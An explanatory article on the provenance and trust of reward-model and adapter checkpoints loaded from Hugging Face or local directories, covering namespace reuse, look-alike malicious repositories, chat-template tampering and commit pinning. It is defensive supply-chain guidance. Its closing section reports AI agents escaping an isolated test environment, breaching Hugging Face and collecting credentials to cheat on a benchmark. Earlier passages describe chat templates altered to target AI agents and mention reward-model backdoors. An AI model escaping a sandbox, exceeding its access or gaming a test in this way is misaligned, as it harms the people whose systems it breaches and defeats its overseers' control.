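# Loading Reward Models and Adapters from a Public Hub or a Local Directory: Provenance and Trust

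## Checkpoints, reward models and the claims a user relies on

A language model is stored as a set of files called a checkpoint. The files contain the numerical weights produced by training, along with the settings and text-processing rules that a program needs to run the model. Researchers and companies publish checkpoints on hubs, which are public services that host each checkpoint in a repository under the publisher's account name. Other teams download these checkpoints and build on them. The company Hugging Face runs the best-known hub and also maintains software libraries for loading and training models.

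Some of the checkpoints that teams download are reward models. A reward model is a language model altered to give any response a single score, which is higher for responses that people would prefer. A team that trains its own model with human feedback can use those scores as the training signal. The team then depends on a file it did not make, from a publisher it may know only by an account name, and a fault in that file can end up in the model it trains.

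### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a model towards goals that are easier to recognise than to write down, such as a considerate tone. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. The developer takes a base model, which can only continue text, and trains it further on instructions paired with good answers, until it replies to questions reliably.
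2. Reward modelling. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. The developer trains a reward model on these comparisons.
3. Reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, writes responses to many prompts. The reward model scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) made this sequence standard. It applied the sequence to OpenAI's GPT-3, using proximal policy optimization (PPO) in the last step. Human raters preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning and a newer form of reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers, such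 as mathematics. That leaves RLHF mostly for style and preference, where there is no answer key to help catch a reward model's mistakes.

Human judgement enters this pipeline in the second step, and the reward model replaces it in the third. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective", so training code usually constrains the policy. In the trainer that Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documents, the policy's reward is the reward model's score minus a penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model (by default a copy of the policy from the start of training). The penalty limits how far the policy can move to raise its score, but it doesn't correct wrong scores.

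### How a reward model learns to score

At each position in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers that represents the text so far. A final layer normally turns that list into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). In the standard reward model that Lambert gives in code, a new linear layer instead turns the list at the last token of the response into one number, the score.

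Training adjusts this layer and the model beneath it on pairs of responses. For a prompt $x$, write $r(x, y^+)$ for the score of the response that people chose and $r(x, y^-)$ for the score of the one they rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the difference between the scores into a probability that a person prefers the first response:

$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

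The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the probability is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1.5, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70, so this pair has a much larger effect on the weight update.

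The loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* notes this property, along with an optional term that pulls scores back towards zero. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and a team cannot recognise a substituted reward model from its scores unless it has the original's scores on the same texts. The same page defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, so an accuracy figure is specific to the pairs it was measured on.

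### The files in a checkpoint

File names vary a little between libraries and years. A checkpoint for Hugging Face's Transformers library typically contains the following.

| File | What it holds | When loading needs it |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors`, or `pytorch_model.bin` in older checkpoints | The weights; large models spread them over several files | Always |
| `config.json` | The architecture: the number of layers, their width, the number of outputs (one, for a reward model) | Always |
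| `tokenizer.json`, `vocab.txt` or similar | The rules that cut text into tokens and number them | To score any text |
| Chat template | The pattern that joins the turns of a conversation into one text, with markers for each speaker | To score conversations |
| Python files | Code for an architecture that the library does not include | Only for such architectures |
| `README.md` | The model card: the publisher's description of the model, its data and its results | Never |

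A reward model's score depends on its tokenizer and chat template as well as its weights, because they determine what text the weights receive. According to the documentation for *TRL*, Hugging Face's library for training with rewards, the trainer loads the reward model's tokenizer automatically unless the user supplies another. Someone could shift the scores of every conversation by editing only the chat template, leaving the weights file unchanged.

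A developer saves a checkpoint to a directory with `save_pretrained()`. `push_to_hub()` then creates a repository under the developer's account and uploads the files. Hugging Face's *Sharing* also describes a web page where an account holder can drag in files, so a repository may contain files that no training program wrote. The training library can fill in settings and results on the model card when it uploads a model, and the owner can later rewrite any line of the card in a browser.

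Each repository keeps its history in Git, the version-control system programmers use for source code. A user can therefore load an exact version by specifying its commit hash, which still refers to that version after the publisher uploads something new.

To load the checkpoint, a user passes `from_pretrained()` a string that is either the name of a repository on the hub or the path to a local directory. According to Hugging Face, TRL's trainer for GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, has a setting that accepts a reward model in the same way. Switching from the hub to a local copy changes one string in the training script.

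### Adapters

Training all the weights of a large model takes a lot of compute, and storing a full copy for every purpose takes a lot of disk space. An adapter lets the developer avoid both by keeping the base model's weights fixed and training only a small number of new ones. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* compares a BERT language model of about 420 MB with an adapter for it of about 260 KB, less than a thousandth of the size. Another common kind, a LoRA adapter, takes up 6.3 MB for a model of 350 million parameters in an example from Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*.

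An adapter checkpoint has its own weights file (`adapter_model.safetensors`, or `adapter_model.bin` in the older format) and a settings file, `adapter_config.json`. It does not contain the base model, which it needs to work. When the loading function finds `adapter_config.json`, it reads the `base_model_name_or_path` entry, fetches the model named there and applies the adapter to it, as Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains. One line of code can therefore load files from two publishers when the user has named only one. The settings file also has an entry for the base model's revision, but that entry is empty in Hugging Face's example files.

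A reward-model adapter usually also needs a layer that produces a score. An ordinary base model has no such layer, so Hugging Face tells developers to train it in full and save it with the adapter.

### An example and five claims

One invented example will serve from here on. A team wants its policy to give better answers but has no human comparisons of its own. It finds a reward-model adapter on a hub under the name `examplelab/rm-adapter`. The model card reports a good benchmark result and gives the base model as `otherlab/base-8b`. The team writes one of these two lines and trains its policy against the result:

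```python
AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained("examplelab/rm-adapter", num_labels=1)
AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained("./rm-adapter", num_labels=1)
```

The first line loads from the hub and the second from a directory on the team's own machines.

Training against a reward model from another account is ordinary practice. To show that its trainer works, Hugging Face gives a command that trains a one-billion-parameter policy for a million episodes against a reward model from the account `cleanrl`, identified only by its repository name. An AI judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred the trained policy's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the model before reinforcement learning. This is decent evidence about this reward model on this task, but it was available only after training.

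By loading the adapter, the team in the example relies on five claims:

1. The publisher is who the team thinks it is.
2. The files that the team loads are the files that the publisher released.
3. Loading them runs no hidden code.
4. The publisher trained them from the stated base model, at the stated revision, on the stated data.
5. They score as reported, also on inputs that nobody has tested.

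These five claims are separate, and any one can fail while the other four hold. A check on one may reveal nothing about the rest.

Take the publisher first. Examplelab closes its account, a stranger registers the free name, and the stranger uploads an exact copy of the old adapter. The files, the training history and the scores are all as the team believes, and only the person behind the name is different. This would be harmless until the stranger's next upload. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, show that the opening is real. They found models that Google's Vertex AI platform still offered for deployment although the authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. They registered one of the abandoned names, put their own model under it and deployed it through Vertex AI. Their model contained code that gave them remote access to the environment in which it ran, so in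 their demonstration claims 1 and 3 failed together. (Google now scans daily for such orphaned models.)

For the second claim, suppose that examplelab is genuine, but a colleague has copied the adapter to a shared directory and converted the weights to a lower numerical precision to save memory. The files now differ from the published ones, although they still come from examplelab, contain no code and produce nearly the same scores. The conversion has not harmed the team so far, but the team would notice a malicious edit to the same directory no sooner than it noticed this one.

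A genuine publisher can also hide code in a checkpoint. Examplelab could release an accurate, honestly described adapter in the older `.bin` format and include an instruction that reports each user's machine name back to the lab without affecting any scores. Hugging Face warns that this format has security vulnerabilities because it relies on pickle, Python's general tool for storing objects, which can execute code as it loads them.

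Of the five claims, the fourth depends most on trusting the publisher, and it can be false through carelessness. A card might describe the training data as human comparisons because its writer forgot that half of the labels came from another language model. The benchmark result would still be correct, because examplelab measured it on the files it released. Nothing in the loading process would expose the mistake, since the program does not read the card. According to Hugging Face, even the base model's name is only recommended, not required, in an adapter's settings file.

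The case for the fifth comes from published research. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading models from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and some on Meta's Llama. It describes two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favoured variants of "Freedom". Across 27 similar, favourably worded prompts, the Llama-based models as a group ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. The paper classes these differences as a medium-sized effect.

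No one had misdescribed these models, and their benchmark results may be accurate, but those results do not show which of the two tendencies a team is about to train into its policy. This case is mild because neither answer is an error. A backdoor, meaning behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, would be far worse, and an ordinary test set would almost certainly not contain the trigger.

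### Integrity, authenticity, provenance and trustworthiness

These four words often turn up as near-synonyms in discussions of published models, though they correspond to different claims on the list.

The second claim is integrity, which means that the file's bytes have not changed since publication. The usual evidence is a file hash, a short value computed from the bytes that changes if any of them does. Checking the hash against an expected value is only as reliable as the source of that value. If the team copies it from the repository page, a stranger who controls the page can replace both the file and the hash, and the two will still match.

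Authenticity ties the bytes to an identity, so it covers the first claim and depends on the second. An authentic file comes from examplelab, but examplelab may still be incompetent or dishonest.

Provenance is the record of where the checkpoint came from: its publisher, base model, revision, data and training run. The fourth claim is that this record is true. An excellent reward model may have no record, and even a detailed record may be false. A signature is a cryptographic statement that a particular party vouches for the record, so it would identify who vouched for a false record but would not correct it.

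Whether a checkpoint is trustworthy depends on what a team uses it for, so its files alone can't settle the question. The team can investigate two parts of that question itself, the third and fifth claims, by inspecting the files before loading them and scoring its own examples afterwards. A reward model that examplelab built to compare summaries may deserve trust for that task but none for medical advice, even though the files, the publisher and the honest record are the same.

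## Account names, repository names and revisions

The team in the example might defend its line of code like this: "We trust examplelab. Our code names examplelab's repository. So we load what examplelab published." Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because the argument silently assumes four more things:

- The account called `examplelab` belongs to the people the team has in mind.
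- It still belongs to them on the day the code runs.
- The repository still holds the files that the team examined.
- Every file the code loads comes from that repository.

The last assumption is false for almost every adapter, since the base model usually comes from somewhere else. Security researchers have documented cases where the other three were false.

### How the hub finds a repository

According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, a repository name consists of a namespace, which is a user's or organisation's name, followed by the repository's own name. Users can manage repositories only in their own namespace or in that of an organisation that has given them write access. Two accounts cannot hold the same name at the same time. These rules prevent a stranger from uploading anything to `examplelab/` while the examplelab account exists.

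When the team's script runs, the loading library requests files from the hub by repository name, revision and file name. The hub looks up which repository has that name at that moment. The request does not identify who held the name when the team wrote the script.

If no repository has the name, the hub returns a 404 ("not found"). Someone without access to a private repository gets the same response, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, so a 404 alone does not show that a publisher has gone. If the publisher has transferred the repository to another account, the hub returns a 307 redirect and the library fetches the files from the new address. The user doesn't have to change anything and may never notice.

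Hugging Face restricts who can make such a transfer. To move a repository between two organisations, for example, a user needs admin rights in the first and at least write rights in the second. A redirect is therefore created by someone who had authority over the repository, whereas registering an unused account name requires nobody's permission.

### What happens to a freed name

If examplelab deletes its account and the adapter with it, scripts that load `examplelab/rm-adapter` stop with a 404. If a stranger then takes over the freed name, as Saraf and Balassiano did in their demonstration, the scripts can run again with the stranger's files. The 404 is a warning, but a maintainer who sees the script recover may conclude that the hub had a temporary fault.

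After a transfer, the team can end up loading a stranger's files without seeing an error. Suppose a larger company, biglab, buys examplelab, moves the adapter to `biglab/rm-adapter` and deletes the old account. The redirect keeps the team's script working. Then a stranger registers `examplelab` and creates a new `rm-adapter` there. The hub gives this repository priority over the redirect, so the team's next load fetches the stranger's files, even though the genuine adapter is still available from biglab.

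Renaming an account also frees its name. On Hugging Face's forum, a user now called MaxwellMeyer wanted to give a personal account's name to an organisation but had already used the one name change allowed. A respondent renamed the account and told the user that the organisation could now take the old name. In *Claiming inactive username*, an undated thread on the same forum, someone replying for Hugging Face wrote that the company neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names. Under that policy, a dormant publisher's name becomes available to others only if the publisher deletes or renames its account.

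Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions only Google's remedy. There is no sign that Hugging Face has since changed its rule on freed names, though it could have done so without announcing it. A team should assume that anyone can register a freed name.

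The code host GitHub retires some combinations of owner and repository name, and anyone who tries to reuse one gets an error, according to GitHub's *username reference*. When an owner renames an account, GitHub also permanently retires the old name of any public container image (a packaged program ready to run) with more than 5,000 downloads. A similar threshold on a model hub would protect popular models but might not protect a little-used reward-model adapter.

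### Reusable names in cloud catalogues and open-source code

Saraf and Balassiano work for Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They looked for account names that were available to register but still in use. They found such names on Google's Vertex AI by checking whether the account that published each Hugging Face model offered there still existed.

They then carried out the takeover and gained access to a dedicated container with limited scope inside Google's cloud. They repeated it on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, whose catalogue also includes many Hugging Face models. There they obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that hosts the model, and described this as a first foothold in the customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code from each repository after the demonstration.

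A customer of these platforms picks a model from a catalogue run by Google or Microsoft and may never visit Hugging Face, but the risk still passes from one catalogue to the next. Google's data-science site, Kaggle, also offered several models with reusable names.

Saraf and Balassiano searched GitHub for open-source code that calls Hugging Face's loading functions, extracted the model names and checked whether each author's name was available. They found thousands of susceptible repositories, some of them well known. Some of these repositories referred to deleted models, and others to transferred models whose redirects still worked, so their users had no reason to investigate. Reusable names also appeared in documentation, example notebooks and default settings. A default is easy to overlook, because a user who leaves the setting blank may load the model without ever reading its name.

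The two cloud demonstrations are strong evidence that the attack works, but there is little evidence of how much harm it has done. Saraf and Balassiano describe no criminal use of it, and "thousands" is a count of code repositories, some of which may have no active users.

Google received a report of the Vertex AI problem in February 2025. Its daily scan now marks a model as "verification unsuccessful" and blocks deployment if the model author's account no longer exists. If the scan checks only whether an account with that name exists, a stranger could avoid detection by registering the name before the next scan.

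### Look-alike accounts

An impersonator doesn't have to wait for a name to become free. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, as `openai/privacy-filter`. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone then published `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. Only OpenAI can upload to `openai/`, but any account can name a repository `privacy-filter`.

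The security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in the imitation on 7 May. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real PDF. The only difference was an instruction to clone the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Some of the accounts that had liked the repository also followed an account called `anthfu`, which had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April. Their names were taken partly from Qwen, DeepSeek and other known models.

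A larger set of imitations appeared that autumn. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, summarises an investigation by the company Pluto Security, which found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The uploader passed them off as small test versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2 and aimed them at people who run models on GPU servers. Instead of a model, the most downloaded one, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Hugging Face removed the accounts behind the first wave, and 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy from another account was still available.

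An account can also return under a different name. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company JFrog traced a fake "tuned" version of Meta's Llama to an AI agent using a newly created account. Five hours later the same account returned under a new name with a second malicious repository. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims. A team that had blocked the account by its original name would have missed the second repository.

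None of these imitations offered a reward model. The attackers wanted passwords or computing power, so they copied models that many people look for. Someone who wanted to influence one team's training would choose a less famous name, and the imitation might attract less attention.

### Downloads, likes and verification marks

Before Hugging Face removed it, the fake Privacy Filter had reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and the names of the accounts that liked it support this. All but ten of the 667 names fit one of two patterns: 504 combined a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits.

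The download count does not measure how many computers were infected. Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, described malware distributed to "more than 240,000 computers", but one program can download the same repository thousands of times, and a downloaded script does nothing until someone runs it. The same caution applies to `qwen2-tiny`, which had 28,412 downloads by 28 October although it contained no model. Pluto Security itself warns that downloads are not infections, as Antipov notes. The more direct traces were small. The attacker's main wallet held about $5,000, and nine machines, probably from one cluster, began mining together and stopped about six minutes later. There were probably other victims, but the download count can't be used to estimate how many.

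A low download count doesn't show that a repository is safe either. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an earlier imitation, a 10.2 KB file that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. It had only 108 downloads after three days. None of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it, though some had not finished. The file size would have been a better clue than the popularity figures, since a language model's weights are far larger.

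An older account isn't necessarily trustworthy either. In late November 2026, JFrog found 175 Hugging Face accounts hosting 3,501 pages that led visitors to malware disguised as game cheats. The attackers had registered most of those accounts the year before and created all the pages on a single day, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. On GitHub, accounts in the same campaign had given one another about 340,000 stars, the site's equivalent of likes.

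Verification marks can be more informative if the team knows what the verifier checked. The green check mark beside a model in Vertex AI meant that Google had verified that the model could run on the platform. Saraf and Balassiano found that the mark remained after the author had gone. A hub's badge for a verified organisation confirms identity, so it would help a reader distinguish OpenAI from Open-OSS, but it does not mean that anyone has reviewed each file the account uploads. A missing badge proves little, because a small but genuine lab may never have sought one. A script that loads a model by name does not check for badges.

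For a lab like examplelab, a link from its own website or paper is better evidence than any of these counts, because an impersonator would have to alter the website or paper too. But an old link, like old code, may contain a name that now belongs to someone else.

### Branches, tags and commit hashes

Even when a user has found the right account, its owner can later change the files. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, reports on five malicious repositories that the security group Malspark found among more than 3.27 million on Hugging Face. The owners of two new accounts had published the models and let the downloads accumulate. On 26 November 2026 they changed the models' chat templates. Two of the models then began their replies with a command for the user to paste into a terminal. The other three targeted AI agents that can run commands themselves. The five had 2,807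 downloads by the time Hugging Face took them down three days later. The attack required no takeover or false address because the accounts' owners made the change themselves.

Git offers three ways to refer to a version of a repository, and they differ in who can change what they refer to.

A branch is a named line of development. Its name refers to the newest commit (saved version) on that line, so it refers to a new commit after every upload to the branch. On Hugging Face the default branch is `main`, which the loading functions use unless the user specifies another revision.

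A tag, such as `v1.0`, is a name for one commit. It normally stays on that commit, but the repository owner can delete it and reuse the name for a different one.

A commit hash is a 40-character string that Git computes from the files, their history and details such as the author and date. For a large weights file, the commit stores a small pointer that includes the file's own hash, so changing the weights also changes the commit hash. The owner cannot assign an existing hash to other contents. (Researchers have produced pairs of files with the same SHA-1 hash, the kind Git uses here, but nobody has publicly shown how to make a new file match an existing hash.) The team still relies on the hub to send the files that belong to the commit.

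Pinning means passing that hash to the loading function. The two calls below apply the adapter to a base model that the program has already loaded as `base`:

```python
# Not pinned: loads whatever main holds today
PeftModel.from_pretrained(base, "examplelab/rm-adapter")

# Pinned to one commit
PeftModel.from_pretrained(base, "examplelab/rm-adapter",
    revision="9b2e4c7a1d5f8036e4a9c2b7d0f16385ae7c4d21")
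```

The difference between the two calls depends on what has happened to the account since the team recorded the hash.

| Event | Without a hash | With the earlier hash |
|---|---|---|
| Examplelab uploads a new version | New version | Old version |
| Examplelab transfers the repository, and nobody has taken the old name | Newest version, through the redirect | Old version, through the redirect |
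| Examplelab deletes its account and the repository | Error | Error |
| A stranger registers the freed name and uploads other files | The stranger's files | Error, because the commit doesn't exist there |
| A stranger registers the name, restores the full Git history and adds a commit | The stranger's files | Old version |
| An intruder steals examplelab's password and uploads a commit | The intruder's files | Old version, or an error if the intruder erases the history |

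Whether a stranger's copy contains the old commit depends on how the stranger made it. The hub's duplicate function squashes a model's Git history, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, and so does downloading the files and uploading them again. A manual copy with Git can preserve the history and its hashes. The old hash doesn't lead to new files in either case.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, but they report no test of loading a pinned revision from a name they had taken over. The outcomes in the table follow from how Git computes hashes. In the worst outcome, the team loses access to the adapter, which keeping a local copy would prevent. The greater danger may come just after the error, when someone in a hurry deletes the `revision` argument to get the script running again.

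A team has to find every model name in its code before it can pin anything. Saraf and Balassiano advise scanning for these names, including in default arguments and comments, as a company would for any other software dependency.

### Pins that lead to the wrong files

A hash identifies a set of files exactly, but it doesn't show whether they are the right ones. Suppose the team finds a forum post that recommends a hash of `examplelab/rm-adapter` because it "fixes the padding bug". The commit may come from a pull request, a change that an outsider has proposed and the owner may never have accepted. Hugging Face stores pull requests inside the target repository, under references such as `refs/pr/7`, and its libraries can load files from there. The team's code could therefore contain examplelab's name and an exact hash but still load a stranger's files. To rule this out, the team should check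 that the hash appears in the history of `main`, where only people with write access can put it. The owner can also prevent the problem by disabling pull requests in the repository's settings.

If the team pins the adapter after a stranger has taken over the name, its code will keep loading the stranger's version. The dates in the commit history cannot rule out a takeover, because whoever makes a Git commit can set its date. The team needs a commit hash from before the takeover. An old training log may contain one, and so may a colleague's machine, since Hugging Face's library stores each download in a folder named after its commit hash. The best time to record the hash is when the team evaluates the adapter, so that the test results and the hash refer to the same files.

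Adapters add a third difficulty. Pinning `examplelab/rm-adapter` fixes its settings file, and with it the name `otherlab/base-8b`. If the file's entry for the base model's revision is empty, as in Hugging Face's examples, the name leads to whatever `main` holds at otherlab that day. Otherlab could upload a new version or lose its account name, and the pinned adapter would then sit on different weights. The team can avoid this by loading the base model itself, with its own hash:

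```python
base = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    "otherlab/base-8b", num_labels=1,
    revision="c71f0a935be8d26407a1f9c3e65b82d04f39a7be")

tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(
    "examplelab/rm-adapter",
    revision="9b2e4c7a1d5f8036e4a9c2b7d0f16385ae7c4d21")
```

The second call has its own hash because a program usually loads the tokenizer separately, and a hash passed to one call has no effect on the next. The chat template comes with the tokenizer, so without the second hash, the Malspark trick of changing only the template would still work on a team that had pinned all of its weights.

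## Loading from a local directory instead of the hub

Pinning fixes which version of the adapter the team loads, but the team still needs the hub to be online and to supply the right files. The team can avoid this dependence by copying the adapter to its own disk and giving the loading function the local path. This protects against later changes by other people, but it makes some other faults harder to find.

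### How the loading code reads a name

`from_pretrained()` accepts a local path or a repository name in the same argument. Transformers first looks for a directory with that name, resolving relative paths from the current working directory. If the directory exists, Transformers loads the files from it. Otherwise, it treats the string as a repository name.

| String in the code | If the folder exists | If it doesn't |
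|---|---|---|
| `./rm-adapter` | Loads the folder | Error, because a repository name can't have this form |
| `examplelab/rm-adapter` | Loads the folder | Loads examplelab's repository |
| `models/rm-adapter` | Loads the folder | Requests `rm-adapter` from a hub account called `models` |

A local folder called `examplelab/rm-adapter` can therefore take the place of the hub repository without any change to the code. Transformers' error message for a failed load includes advice to check for a local directory with the same name, which suggests that many users have had this problem. It can happen by accident, because developers often name a training run's output folder after the repository where they plan to publish the result. A later script may then load a half-trained checkpoint from disk instead of the finished one. The same script would load the published files if someone ran it from another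 directory.

Pinning a commit hash doesn't stop Transformers from loading a local folder whose path matches the model's hub name, because a plain folder has no revisions and Transformers ignores the `revision` argument when it loads one. An outsider could exploit this by proposing a change to the team's code that adds such a folder. A reviewer would see the correct name and hash in the script, but the program would load the outsider's files.

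The opposite mistake, loading from the hub instead of a local directory, can happen when the folder is missing. Suppose the team keeps its copy in `models/rm-adapter` on a network disk, and the disk fails to mount. The library finds no folder, so it looks for a repository of that name on the hub. Usually none exists and the load fails, but whoever holds the `models` account could put an adapter there. Starting every local path with `./` or `/` prevents it from being mistaken for a repository name.

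Loading an adapter from a local path can still require network access, because the library fetches the base model, `otherlab/base-8b`, from the hub unless the team supplies it. Replacing that name in the settings file with a local path avoids the download on one machine, but people elsewhere can't use that path to find the base model.

### The cache and offline mode

A team that loads by repository name already has a local copy. Hugging Face's libraries keep the files they download in a cache, by default under `~/.cache/huggingface/hub`, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*. Each repository has its own folder there. Under the layout in Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, the folder for the adapter would look like this:

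```
models--examplelab--rm-adapter/
  refs/main               the commit that main referred to at the last download
  blobs/                  the files, each named after its hash
  snapshots/9b2e4c7a.../  one folder per commit, with links to the blobs
```

The links save space. In Hugging Face's example, two revisions of a model have different README files but the same weights, and the cache stores the 321 MB weights file only once. When a publisher updates a branch, the library downloads the changed files and leaves the old ones in place. On Windows machines that don't support such links, the library puts the files directly in the snapshot folders, so the file names don't contain the hashes.

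The cache preserves the repository name and commit hash, which an ordinary copy often loses, but it doesn't record who controlled the account. If a stranger takes over `examplelab`, their commits go into the same folder as the genuine ones, and after the next download `refs/main` contains the hash of the stranger's commit.

Setting the environment variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` stops the libraries from contacting the hub. The argument `local_files_only=True` does the same for a single call. If the code gives a commit hash, the library loads that snapshot. If it gives only a branch, the library looks up the commit in `refs/main` and loads whatever the machine last downloaded from that branch, so two offline machines can load different adapters from the same line of code.

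The team can check that it has copied every model by running its training script once in offline mode, where loading a missing file causes an error.

### Checking a local copy against the hub

The library doesn't recompute a file's hash each time it loads the file from the cache, so it won't notice an edit on disk. Hugging Face's command-line tool, `hf`, which Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* introduces, has a command for checking:

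```
hf cache verify examplelab/rm-adapter \
    --revision 9b2e4c7a1d5f8036e4a9c2b7d0f16385ae7c4d21
```

According to hanouticelina (2025), who proposed it, the command lists the hub's files for the revision and matches them with the local snapshot. It then looks for files missing from either side and compares the hashes. An unexpected extra file deserves as much attention as a changed one, since it may contain code.

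A match shows that the local files were the same as the hub's files for that revision when checked. The check is impossible if the repository no longer exists.

### What a local copy protects against

The team's copy doesn't change when the repository does. If Examplelab loses its password, transfers the adapter or deletes its account, the next training run will go ahead as before. This stability is most of what people want when they repeat an experiment.

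However, other people can change a copy kept in a shared directory. Such a directory often lets everyone in a department write to it and, unlike a repository, keeps no history, so an edit may leave no trace except a new modification date.

A local copy also keeps any problems the adapter had when it was copied. Hugging Face removed the models that Malspark found, but anyone who had already copied one still has its malicious chat template. The copy still loads from a local path, whereas loading the model by name would give an error that might lead the user to investigate.

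The team also misses corrections for the same reason. If examplelab discovers that it swapped the labels on some of its training pairs and uploads a better adapter, the team will go on using the bad one. A pinned load has this drawback too, but the team can use the commit hash to look up what examplelab has changed since. Files on disk can also still run code when a program loads them. For example, a flaw in Diffusers, Hugging Face's image-generation library, affected local snapshots as well.

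The most serious loss in practice may be the record of where the files came from. A folder called `rm-adapter` doesn't show the account name, commit hash or author. The model card may mention examplelab, but anyone with access to the folder can edit the card. Without the repository name and commit hash, the team can't look for corrections or tell another lab exactly what it used.

### Two copies of the same adapter

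An engineer on the team copies the adapter to `/shared/rm-adapter` in March. In April examplelab deletes its account, and a stranger registers the name and uploads an adapter altered to favour responses that recommend a particular product. In June a second engineer, who doesn't know about the March copy, downloads `examplelab/rm-adapter` to `/shared/rm-adapter-2`.

When the team finds both folders in September, the folders have the same file names, the same model card, and weights files of the same size. The size of a weights file depends on how many numbers it holds and in what format, and the stranger changed only the numbers' values. Hashing the files shows that the weights differ but not which ones are genuine. The team may well prefer the June copy, because a newer version of a model is usually better.

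Running `hf cache verify` would give a misleading result, because the name `examplelab/rm-adapter` now leads to the stranger's repository. The command would compare both folders with the stranger's files, so the June copy would pass and the March copy would fail.

To identify the genuine adapter, the team needs a record from before April. An old commit hash helps only if the team can match it to one of the folders, for example through a cached snapshot. File hashes recorded in March would be enough, and an older copy at another lab might be too. The team could also rescore the texts from its March evaluation. If only one folder reproduces the old scores, it is probably the March copy. But if none of the texts recommends the product, the stranger's adapter may give the same scores.

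### Trusting the hub operator

A hub operator controls which repository a name leads to, who can upload to it, and which bytes users receive for a given commit. The loading functions largely accept what the hub supplies. If the team already has a genuine commit hash, downloading the repository with Git gives more protection, because Git recomputes the hashes of the files it receives. Git LFS, its extension for large files, does the same for the weights.

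Intruders have got into Hugging Face's systems more than once. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* covers a 2024 breach of the company's app-hosting service that may have exposed private models. A more serious intrusion followed in July 2026.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes that intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. A malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets, letting the agents run code on the company's machines. They then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials its services used. It was still assessing whether they had reached customers' data.

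On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. They had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents had broken in to cheat on the test. The hub seemed a likely place to find the solutions.

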